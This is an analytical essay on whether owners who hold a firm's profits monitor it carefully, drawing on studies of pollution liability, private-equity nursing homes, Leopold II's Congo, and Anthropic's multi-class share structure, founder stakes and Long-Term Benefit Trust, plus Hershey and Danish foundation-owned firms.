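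Before 1998, some regional appeals courts had held parent companies liable if they controlled a polluting subsidiary, or merely had the ability to control it. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly operated the polluting plant. The ruling gave parents new protection in those regions, but courts in other regions had already taken a similarly narrow view.

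Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region and found that the new protection increased toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent over the five years after the ruling. The increase was in waste released into the ground, the main target of Superfund. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies. They could compare plants with the same parent in different regions, so a change in the parent's general policy would not explain the result. They also allowed for changes that affected particular chemicals everywhere.

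The plants polluted more because they cut back on prevention, not because they were busier. Neither output nor employment changed noticeably, but changes to equipment and production processes that reduce waste became 15 to 17 per cent less common. The owners had the same claim on the profit as before, but took less care once they would bear less of the loss.

Most of the increase came from subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, where a parent's protection matters most. It also came mainly from parents close to financial distress or already facing environmental claims, and from companies whose managers would gain if the share price became more volatile. Share options can give managers this incentive, because options gain value when the price rises but can't be worth less than zero when it falls. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such harm from options at banks, so the effect of options may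 depend on the business.

Investors seem to have understood the protection's value. Shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1 per cent more than expected around the time of the Supreme Court oral arguments. Part of this gain probably came at the expense of people who would live with the waste or pay to remove it.

A rise of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, which suggests that regulation, concern for reputation and the subsidiaries' own assets still restrained most polluters. The figures measure pounds of waste rather than illnesses, and Akey and Appel said they could not rigorously estimate the overall effect on welfare in this setting. Still, their study is a much better test of whether liability affects an owner's care than a comparison of companies that chose their own ownership structure.

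### Patients who cannot judge their care

Nursing-home patients deal with the firm, unlike people who live beside a toxic dump, but many can't judge their care or easily move elsewhere. They also pay for little of it themselves, since the government provides about 75 per cent of the average American nursing home's revenue. An owner who cuts quality in ways patients can't see may therefore lose little income.

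Private equity funds buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years, so they have an unusually strong interest in the residual. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes increased deaths among Medicare patients by 11 per cent. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means 16 or 17 more deaths.

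The study covered 4.2 million short-stay patients at about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes. Gupta and colleagues counted deaths during the stay and the next 90 days. A simple comparison of the change in deaths at purchased homes with the change at others showed an increase of only about 2 per cent. But this understated the harm, because the new owners had also begun to admit healthier patients, who should have died less often.

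To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients prefer a home near where they live (the median distance was 4.8 miles). Whether a patient lives closer to a home that private equity owns or to another home is partly a matter of chance, so they compared patients by distance, which produced the 11 per cent figure. This method would mislead if people who lived near the purchased homes were sicker in ways that the records missed. Gupta and colleagues found no such relationship among the risks they could observe.

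The purchased homes provided 3 per cent fewer hours of care from nursing assistants, who help patients move, keep them company and clean their rooms. They also hired more registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk, who may have suffered more from the shortage of assistants. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with larger debts.

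Some patients benefited slightly. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found homes had more nurses after private equity purchases in competitive markets, but fewer where they faced little competition. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, though it didn't look at deaths. Private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the effects might differ at other homes.

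The comparison homes were also for-profit, so the study doesn't compare owners who keep the profit with nonprofits. It shows what can happen when owners have more debt and a stronger incentive to make money, but lose little money when a patient dies. Gupta and colleagues thought private equity firms would probably behave differently if the government paid homes in a way that better matched patients' interests. The drive for profit could then benefit patients.

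### The king who owned a colony

Leopold II of Belgium, unlike these owners, had an army, and he is the most disturbing example of what a residual claimant may do without outside restraint. He played on the mistrust between Britain, France and Germany to obtain the Congo Free State in 1885 as what VoxEU calls "his own personal colony". In return, he promised to end the slave trade and keep the territory open to free trade.

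The Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to become ruler of the new Congo state, but he did not need its consent to govern there because the link between the two countries was purely personal. He granted land to private companies. One of them, Abir, received a large area in the north and the right to tax its inhabitants in rubber. Officials, soldiers and company agents enforced rubber collection by killing, whipping and mutilating people and taking hostages. Estimates of the fall in population between 1885 and 1908 range from 1.2 million to 10 million, including deaths from disease and famine and a fall in births.

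Olson's stationary bandit protects the people he taxes because he wants to tax them again. Leopold had a large stake in the colony and held it for more than twenty years, yet his regime destroyed much of its population. This may be because he had little to gain from the colony's long-run prosperity. The rubber came from wild plants, and collectors could exhaust an area and move on. Plantations in Asia were also likely to lower the high price of rubber within a few years, which gave him a reason to take as much as possible before then.

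Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, measured some of the lasting damage. The borders of the northern rubber concessions were drawn rather arbitrarily, so people just inside and just outside them should otherwise have been similar. More than a century later, people from areas inside the former concessions had significantly less education and wealth, and significantly worse health. Their village chiefs provided fewer public goods and were less likely to have been elected. But people there were more trusting, more cohesive and more supportive of sharing income.

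Both sides of these borders lay in the Congo Free State, so Lowes and Montero measured the additional effect of the concessions, not the full effect of Leopold's rule. Their comparison probably leaves out much of the harm, because people outside the concessions also suffered under the regime.

Leopold's rule of the Congo proves that a person can hold the profits of a territory, control it for decades and still treat its people atrociously. It doesn't show how often this happens. People remember the case because it was so terrible. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would have to list all the rulers who held similar power and profits, including the mild ones few people remember, and count how many behaved like Leopold.

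Leopold ruled nothing like a tyrant in Belgium, where he was a constitutional monarch who needed the support of ministers and parliament. Racism and distance also made it easier to mistreat the Congolese, so the contrast between his conduct in Belgium and in the Congo doesn't measure the effect of constitutional limits alone. But his personal stake in the Congo did not restrain him there. Campaigners such as Edmund Morel eventually did, by publicising the atrocities until he had to hand the colony over to the Belgian government in 1908.

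### Making owners bear more of the loss

The evidence from New England and from the Bestfoods ruling suggests that how carefully an owner protects outsiders depends heavily on how much of their loss the owner would bear, and that a large share of the profit is not a substitute for bearing that loss.

One remedy is extended liability, which makes owners liable for more than they invested. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. A holder of shares with a face value of 100 could have to pay up to another 100 if the bank failed. Suppose shareholders have invested 100, and a gamble gives them an even chance of gaining 120 or causing a total loss of 250. Under limited liability, they can lose only 100, so they gain 10 on average and take the gamble. Under double liability, they can lose 200, so they would lose 40 on average and refuse it.

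Extended liability complements ownership by adding a reason to watch for dangers to outsiders to the owner's reason, in Alchian and Demsetz's theory, to watch the team for slackness. In early American banking, double liability was also associated with more concentrated shareholdings, and banks in New York and Pennsylvania changed how much they borrowed when double liability replaced limited liability.

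Unlimited liability for shareholders has costs, because people may not buy shares if they could lose their savings over one bad company. But lawmakers could apply it only to those who control a company. Akey and Appel cite an argument by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel that many of the benefits of limited liability for ordinary shareholders don't extend to parent companies. Without limited liability, an ordinary shareholder would have to monitor the managers closely to feel safe. A parent company already runs the subsidiary or chooses the people who do, so making it liable wouldn't require much more monitoring. The same reasoning might apply to a founder with most of the votes.

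Extended liability works much less well against rare disasters. The AI company worth 200 billion dollars, whose launch had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, would have cancelled the launch only if its shareholders stood to lose more than 900 billion. If they were liable for a further 200 billion, the company's full value, they would have only 400 billion at risk and would still gain 50 billion on average by launching.

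Compulsory insurance can cover larger losses by spreading them among many companies, but the insurer has to see how careful each company is and set the right prices. Goodspeed (2017), in *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, points to studies of public deposit insurance, which can encourage banks to take risks if the government designs or prices it badly and regulators don't restrain them. For example, if every bank pays a premium of 1 but a cautious bank costs the insurer 0.5 on average and a reckless one 3, the reckless bank receives a subsidy of 2. An insurer of AI companies might also set the wrong premiums, since it has no long record of accidents to base them on.

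Lawmakers have so far concentrated on making AI companies themselves pay for harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems. These measures could make a company more careful about harms it can afford to compensate, but would do much less about harms that would cost more than its assets.

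Companies already cause harm that they can't pay for. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims. Taking a founder's whole fortune after an AI accident would be a severe penalty even if it paid for little of the damage, but a founder who thought the accident very unlikely might take the risk anyway.

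Liability also depends on courts that the owner can't control. The people of the Congo had no court that could make Leopold pay for what he did, because he headed the state that ran the courts. A company's leader who used AI to seize power over a government would be in a similar position and could refuse to pay.

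## Do AI founders hold the profit that is supposed to discipline them?

Alchian and Demsetz expected an owner to monitor carefully because the owner would bear the firm's losses. The people who control frontier AI companies often bear only a small part of their company's losses. At Anthropic, seven founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote but only about 9 per cent of the residual claim. Even so, each founder's shares were worth nearly 20 billion dollars at the offer price when the company listed in November 2026.

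### Anthropic's five classes of share

Companies that give their founders special votes usually have two classes of share. Anthropic has five, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure":

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
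| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions but fills only three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. One of those four appointments also needs further approval.

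Anthropic can sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google together hold 28 per cent of the company's stock but can't vote it, which raises the founders' share of the Class A votes to at least 17 per cent. If the founders all vote the same way, they have nearly 59 per cent of the general vote.

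### Founders, trustees and staff

Any four of the seven founders, a majority, can decide how the Class F share votes. The seven are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

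According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a merger and 70 per cent of the Class A votes favour it, 70 per cent of the Class F votes favour it too, and it passes. The other shareholders gain real influence only when the founders are deadlocked, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private.

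Seven people sharing control can restrain one another, a check that a single controller doesn't have. But these seven left OpenAI together in 2020, and two of them are siblings, so they may be slow to notice each other's faults and even slower to act on them.

Under a September draft of the filing, a founder can lose their place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. The Class F share begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. In the October filing, as Lichtenberg describes it, the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. The share has no fixed end date, so the founders could keep control for decades.

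The trust's Class T share doesn't expire. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and this arrangement relies on the case for a monitor who takes no profit. One of the five trustee posts was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. In October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves.

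The trust's power comes from choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. It does not run the company or set its strategy. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three trust directors on a board of six. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. A trust can therefore lose its majority by being slow to fill a vacancy.

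People disagree about how final the trust's power is. Before the offering, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, but loops presumed that the trust's unpublished agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it. Fortune (2026) reported a paper's argument that such a shareholder power made Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

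That would explain why a share with no claim on profit is worth giving to employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need the staff's support to defeat the trust, so the staff become a check on both.

The employee vote may not be a very independent check. Employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and many also own shares. A Fortune headline put the staff's total gain from the listing at $430 billion. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model because they thought it dangerous, the employees voting on whether to overrule the trust would have a lot of money at stake. But they would also know more about the danger than most shareholders.

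### How much of the residual the founders hold

The founders' percentage depends on which shares one counts. The final prospectus gives 13.22 billion shares after the offering and a private sale to business partners, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million, which brings the total to 13.37 billion. Options, promised employee shares and other commitments bring it to about 18.3 billion.

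The larger count, which includes promised shares, is the better guide to incentives because most of those shares will probably be issued, and their holders will then bear part of any loss. The founders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, an average of 3.4 million each, so a founder who started with 240 million would have about 237 million left.

| | Each founder | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offering, counting promised shares | 1.4% | 10% |
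| After it, counting existing shares only | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| After it, counting promised shares | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| After giving away 80%, counting promised shares | 0.26% | 1.8% |
| Value at the offer price of 83 dollars | 19.6 billion dollars | 137 billion dollars |

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to charitable causes, a pledge Fortune valued at 112 billion dollars. Its effect on their incentives depends on how much they value that giving. A founder who cares about it as much as about personal spending still has a reason to keep the shares valuable. Once the charity sells the shares, though, the founder has much less stake in the company's profit.

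The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the cash flow. On the Class F share alone, it is 50.1 minus 9.1, or 41 percentage points, and the pledge would increase it to 48. It could grow further because, according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. If all seven founders did that, they would together hold about 0.18 per cent of the company, and each would still have shares worth nearly 400 million dollars at the offer price.

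The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2 per cent of Anthropic even before the offering, among the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. AI is expensive to develop, so Anthropic's founders sold much of the company long before it was profitable.

### The other founders

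The balance between profit and power varies widely among founders at the other large AI companies. The figures below for SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, predate both the merger and SpaceX's 2026 listing. Reuters reported that the listing concentrated power with Musk. The cash-flow figures for Meta and all the figures for Alphabet are approximate and reflect holdings in 2025. The figure for Zuckerberg's votes comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

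| Founder | Share of cash flow | Share of votes | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 9% | 50.1% or more, but for only three of seven directors | A board on which the trust elects four of seven |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 42% before the merger | About 79% before the merger | Nobody without his votes |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13.5% | About 60% | Nobody without his votes |
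| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet | About 12% | About 52% | Nobody, if the two vote together |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 | None | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |

Musk comes closest to Alchian and Demsetz's owner, with a very large share of the profit and power over who runs the firm. He is also the hardest to remove. Altman was in almost the opposite position in 2025. He had neither shares nor votes, so only his salary, his reputation and the board discouraged him from shirking. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so each needs the other to control Alphabet. They no longer run the company day to day, so they can use their votes to monitor its chief executive as well as to protect themselves.

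A big stake and a secure position often go together, because a founder who keeps more shares usually keeps more votes. It is therefore hard to have a controller who has a lot to lose but can still be dismissed. Anthropic has tried to avoid having a controller nobody can dismiss by letting disinterested trustees elect most of the board. But this leaves neither the founders nor the trustees with the share of the profit that the 1972 theory would give them.

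### Percentages or dollars?

A founder who owns 1.3 per cent of Anthropic loses 1.3 cents of every dollar the company wastes, but would lose about $2 billion if the company's value fell by a tenth. Economists have disagreed about which of these numbers measures the founder's incentive to behave well.

In *CEO Incentives and Firm Size*, Baker and Hall (2004) found that chief executives of the largest companies they studied gained about a tenth as much from each extra dollar of firm value as those of the smallest, but held shares worth roughly ten times as much. They argued that the right measure of incentives depends on how much more a manager's actions matter in a bigger firm.

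Compare an Anthropic founder with someone who owns half of a firm worth 40 million dollars:

| | Cost to an Anthropic founder | Cost to the small firm's owner |
|---|---|---|
| A perquisite that costs the firm 1 million dollars | 13,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| Neglect that reduces the firm's value by 10 per cent | 2 billion dollars | 2 million dollars |

Demsetz's figures for large manufacturers suggested this pattern. The percentage of the firm an owner holds matters for perquisites, which cost the same number of dollars in a firm of any size, while the dollar value of the stake matters for strategy, because bad strategy does damage in proportion to the firm's size.

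Edmans, Gabaix and Landier (2009), in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, built a theory of chief executives' pay on this distinction. In their model, a chief executive's effort changes the firm's value by a percentage. A small ownership share can then be enough, and the share needed falls as firms get bigger. A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. If slacking is worth G to the manager and reduces the value of a firm worth V by a fraction d, the manager will work as long as the ownership share α satisfies

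αdV > G.

Suppose that slacking would be worth $100 million to an Anthropic founder and would reduce the company's value by a tenth. At the offer price, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion including promised shares, so the loss would be $150 billion. A founder would therefore prefer working if they held more than about 0.07 per cent of the company. A founder who started with 1.3 per cent and gave away 80 per cent of that stake would still hold nearly four times that threshold, but one who gave away 98 per cent would fall below it and prefer to slack.

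The calculation leaves out how rich the founders are. A person with 20 billion dollars may demand more money for giving up a holiday than a person with 20 million, because extra money would change the richer person's life so little. Edmans and his co-authors allow for this by assuming that managers value leisure more as their pay rises. They therefore measure incentives by how much a manager's wealth changes when the firm's value changes by 1 per cent, divided by annual pay. Dario Amodei's pay in 2025 was nearly 18 million dollars, mostly in shares and options. The founders' incentives are very strong by this measure, since at the offer price a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost a founder about 196 million dollars, or eleven years of such pay.

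The founders probably have enough at stake to discourage shirking, and the lock-up on their shares strengthens that incentive for now. Bercea reports that most of the shares can't be sold until late 2027, with some released in stages before then. The incentive will weaken if the founders sell or give away most of their shares but stay in charge.

Share ownership, however, is a weak safeguard against self-dealing. Edmans and his co-authors conclude that direct monitoring is a better remedy for perquisites than incentive pay. For example, if a founder persuaded Anthropic to pay 1 billion dollars too much for a company that he or she owned, the founder would gain 1 billion and lose 13 million on the Anthropic shares. Even a holding worth 20 billion dollars would do almost nothing to prevent this, so auditors, courts and directors who don't depend on the founder have to prevent it.

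Neither measure is much use for judging overreach, and the dollar measure can even mislead. A founder who would make 2 billion dollars from a 10 per cent rise in the share price has a strong incentive to take risks that could produce one, including risks to strangers. A founder who wants power beyond the firm may also be willing to give up a few billion dollars for it, especially if they already plan to give most of their money away.

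### Why should outside investors have votes?

Alchian and Demsetz asked in a footnote why outside investors should have votes at all. Special votes, which give control to people who hold little of the residual, may therefore depart less from the 1972 theory than they appear to.

Alchian and Demsetz, who credited the law professor Henry Manne with prompting the idea, suggested that shareholders might be less like joint owners than like lenders who buy shares instead of bonds because they are more optimistic about the firm. Someone who invests because they trust the manager may not want other shareholders to be able to remove that manager. Alchian and Demsetz thought such an investor might sensibly buy non-voting shares and rely on the laws against fraud and embezzlement for protection.

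In Anthropic's offering, seven companies, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, paid 26 billion dollars for Class N shares, which have no vote. They paid 83 dollars a share, the same price the public paid for Class A shares, which have a vote. These buyers apparently didn't need a discount to give up the vote, which was unlikely to decide anything.

This is weak evidence about the value of votes in general. Most of the seven buyers also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so they had other reasons to invest, and their shares usually turn into Class A when sold to an outsider. Suppliers also have contracts that protect them in ways their shares don't, as Zinner points out, while ordinary shareholders have no such contracts.

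The footnote creates a difficulty for the paper's main argument. If outside shareholders hold most of the residual claim but don't monitor anybody, most of that claim isn't disciplining a monitor. Discipline has to come from the manager's own share, competition from other firms and the law. These may be enough to keep a manager with a large stake from looting the firm, but they are less reassuring when the manager's stake is 1 per cent and outsiders can't replace the manager.

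Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, gave a fuller defence of founder control, arguing that founders want control mainly so they can pursue a strategy they believe will earn exceptional returns but can't yet prove to anyone else. Suppose the market values a conventional plan at 100 and the founder's plan at 80, but the founder is sure that the founder's plan is worth 200. Shareholders with votes may replace the founder before finding out who is right. If the founder keeps control and turns out to be right, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. This distinguishes a vision from private benefits of control, which the controller doesn't share.

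Henry Ford, for example, left one car company in 1902 after falling out with his backers, who turned it into Cadillac. At his next company, one of the main investors wanted to concentrate on expensive cars. Ford bought him out in 1906, gained a majority of the shares and launched the cheap Model T two years later. Everyone who kept their shares did extremely well.

Anthropic's founders have a vision of this kind, but they also have one that could reduce profit. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. For example, it chose not to develop image and video generators so it could use its computers for research and safety. Goshen and Hamdani's argument applies if that choice makes the company more successful in the end. But if the choice sacrifices profit to protect outsiders, shareholders benefit only as members of the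 public. In that case, the best argument for special votes is that shareholders with full voting power might force the founders to be less careful. This could be true, but the argument relies on the founders' good intentions rather than their share of the profit.

### When a controller owns very little

A founder's advantages can fade, as Henry Ford's did over thirty years. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argued against permanent special votes because this tends to happen. The business changes, the founder gets older, and someone who was right about the first product may be wrong about the fifth. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the losses from their mistakes.

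A controller may refuse to give up special votes even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose ordinary voting would raise a company's value from 100 to 110, but the founder would lose private benefits worth 2. A founder with 30 per cent of the shares would gain 3 and lose 2, and so would agree. A founder with 5 per cent would gain only 0.5 and would refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that special votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Anthropic's Class F share has no such time limit. It depends instead on how many founders remain, which is a poor test of whether they are still the right people.

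*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) found that many companies with special voting shares let the controller sell down to less than a tenth of the shares without losing control. It also argued that the danger grows at an increasing rate as the controller's stake shrinks. The arithmetic resembles Olson's rule for rulers. A controller who owns a share α of the company will take a private benefit worth 1 dollar as long as it costs the company less than 1/α dollars.

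| The controllers' stake | Loss to the company they will accept for each dollar of private benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 dollars |
| 13.5% (Zuckerberg) | 7 dollars |
| 9.1% (Anthropic's founders now) | 11 dollars |
| 1.8% (after their pledge) | 55 dollars |
| 0.18% (after giving away 98%) | About 550 dollars |

Selling down from 50 to 13.5 per cent adds 5 dollars to the acceptable loss, while selling down from 1.8 to 0.18 per cent adds almost 500. These figures are limits rather than predictions, because a controller who takes no private benefits does no damage at any percentage, and Anthropic's founders can't take private benefits at will while the trust controls most of the board. But the table shows why giving shares to charity, usually a sign of good character, can weaken a person's motivation to monitor well if that person keeps the votes.

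### What happens to companies with special votes

When every share has one vote, a manager who buys more shares gets both more profit and more power, so Morck and his colleagues could only guess which of them caused the rise and fall in value. In companies that have shares with special voting rights, two founders can have the same power but very different shares of the profit, so studies of these companies can separate the two effects.

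*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares. Firm value rose with the insiders' share of the cash flow and fell with their share of the votes, as the theory of residual claims predicts. Because founders choose these structures, the paper also tried to separate cause from effect by using features that predict a two-class structure but shouldn't affect firm value directly. The resulting estimates were about the same size but less certain.

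Anthropic's founders have the combination that did worst in this study, a small share of the profit and a majority of the votes. But none of the companies in the study had anything like Anthropic's trust, and Anthropic's founders control three of seven directors, which is much less control than most founders in that position have.

The effect of special votes on a company's value also seems to change over time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compared companies that had special votes with similar companies that didn't. Investors valued the companies with special votes more highly at first, but this advantage disappeared roughly six to nine years after listing, while the gap between the controllers' votes and their share of the cash flow tended to grow. This supports both sides, since a founder's vision may be worth protecting in a company's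 first years on the market, but Bebchuk and Kastiel may be right that the protection shouldn't last for ever. Anthropic listed only in November 2026, so if its special votes follow the same pattern, the decline is still some years away.

Investors still buy shares in such companies. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. Since 1980, technology companies with special votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those without special votes have trailed by 2.4 points.

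Those returns are evidence against the view that founders with special votes usually rob their shareholders as soon as they have the money, but they don't prove that special votes are good for shareholders. Founders can demand special votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies are likely to have them. Three years is also too short to catch the decline that Cremers and his co-authors found.

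All of these studies measure what shareholders gain or lose, but shareholders' votes can also matter to outsiders, as they did at Meta. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns over the issue. Zuckerberg's share of the full amount would be about 2.4 billion, which evidently wasn't enough to persuade him to listen sooner. He held about 60 per cent of the votes, so he could defeat the activists' proposals however other shareholders voted. The activists might have lost even without his special votes, since most shareholders may have preferred the profits.

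## Do nonprofits that own companies monitor them?

Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders own part of the profit of the companies they control, but when a nonprofit controls a company, the people in charge own none of it. A nonprofit that owns shares is legally a residual claimant like any other shareholder, because its wealth rises and falls with the company's. But the nondistribution constraint stops the directors who vote those shares from keeping any of the gains. If a company wastes 100 million dollars, a charity that owns 30 per cent of it loses 30 million, but the charity's directors lose none of their own money.

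Alchian and Demsetz's argument suggests that companies owned by nonprofits should be slackly run. OpenAI is one such company, but its nonprofit has held ordinary shares only since October 2025. There is much more evidence about chocolate makers, brewers and hospitals.

### The trust that nearly sold Hershey

The Milton Hershey School Trust pays for a boarding school for about 1,700 poor children in Pennsylvania. It owns about 30 per cent of the Hershey chocolate company and has more than 75 per cent of the votes. In 2002 the trustees decided that too much of the school's money depended on one company, and planned to sell. When the news broke on 25 July, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervised the state's charitable trusts and was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because it might cost local jobs. A court issued a preliminary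 injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale in September, and the share price fell to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, worked out how much of these changes came from the news. They estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the stock market and subtracted that from the actual movements. The plan to sell raised the price by 25.5 per cent, and its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. A single company's shares can jump for many reasons, so they also examined 600 randomly chosen days from the surrounding years and found that movements this large were very rare.

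Klick and Sitkoff concluded that investors thought Hershey was worth $2.7 billion more without the trust in control. The trust's share of that gain was about $850 million. They argued that trustees who monitored well would already have used their votes to make the managers realise this value.

The news almost certainly raised the price, but it is less clear why. Investors may have expected a buyer to manage Hershey better. They may also have expected a rival to pay more because it could combine the two businesses, or simply to overpay. The chewing-gum company Wrigley did bid 89 dollars a share. Klick and Sitkoff replied that the trustees passed up the money, whatever caused the rise. That is a fair criticism of the trustees as investors, but not necessarily as monitors, because even a company with an excellent monitor can be worth more to a rival than it is alone.

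Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) raised another objection in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*: Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the planned sale. This makes gross neglect by the trustees less likely, but it doesn't prove that they monitored well, since Hershey might have done even better under another owner.

The trust's dependence on Hershey had previously made the company timid. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried that swings in cocoa prices would hurt the school, so he rationed chocolate during a boom and built silos for a huge reserve of cocoa beans instead of expanding the factories. A nonprofit owner might make an AI company cautious too, but the successor's caution protected the charity's income rather than the public. A charity that depends on an AI company's profits might be just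 as anxious not to lose customers to a rival.

The attorney general's intervention also shows that the problem of who monitors the monitor can continue above a charity's trustees. Klick and Sitkoff point out that supervising charities usually brings an elected official little political benefit. Here it brought some, because the intervention pleased people who feared for their jobs. The trust gave up $850 million, or about $67,000 for each resident of the town of Hershey. Residents could vote, but most of the children who might have benefited from the money had not yet enrolled in the trust's school.

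### Danish companies without ordinary owners

Denmark provides a much larger sample. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an otherwise ordinary company, usually because the founder gave it the shares late in life. These foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundations' directors get no shares or bonuses. A government office checks that they follow the law and the foundation's charter, but it can't dismiss them just for running the company badly.

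Danish companies owned by foundations have on average been about as profitable as other Danish companies, though they ought to do badly if monitors need a share of the profit. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that they did slightly better among the 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992.

Hansmann and Thomsen give several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which then drop out of the comparison, while foundations usually refuse to sell, so their companies remain in it. Foundations also have trouble raising capital, which can make their companies look more profitable. A company that can afford only its two best projects will have a higher average return than one that also invests in eight decent ones, even if the second company makes more money in total. And small foundation-owned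 companies tend to be less profitable than other small companies. The evidence shows that foundation ownership need not ruin a company, but not that it is better than other forms of ownership.

Foundation-owned companies also borrow less and last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared them with other Danish firms:

| | Foundation-owned | Other firms |
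|---|---|---|
| Average share of assets that owners' capital pays for | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at 30 that are gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

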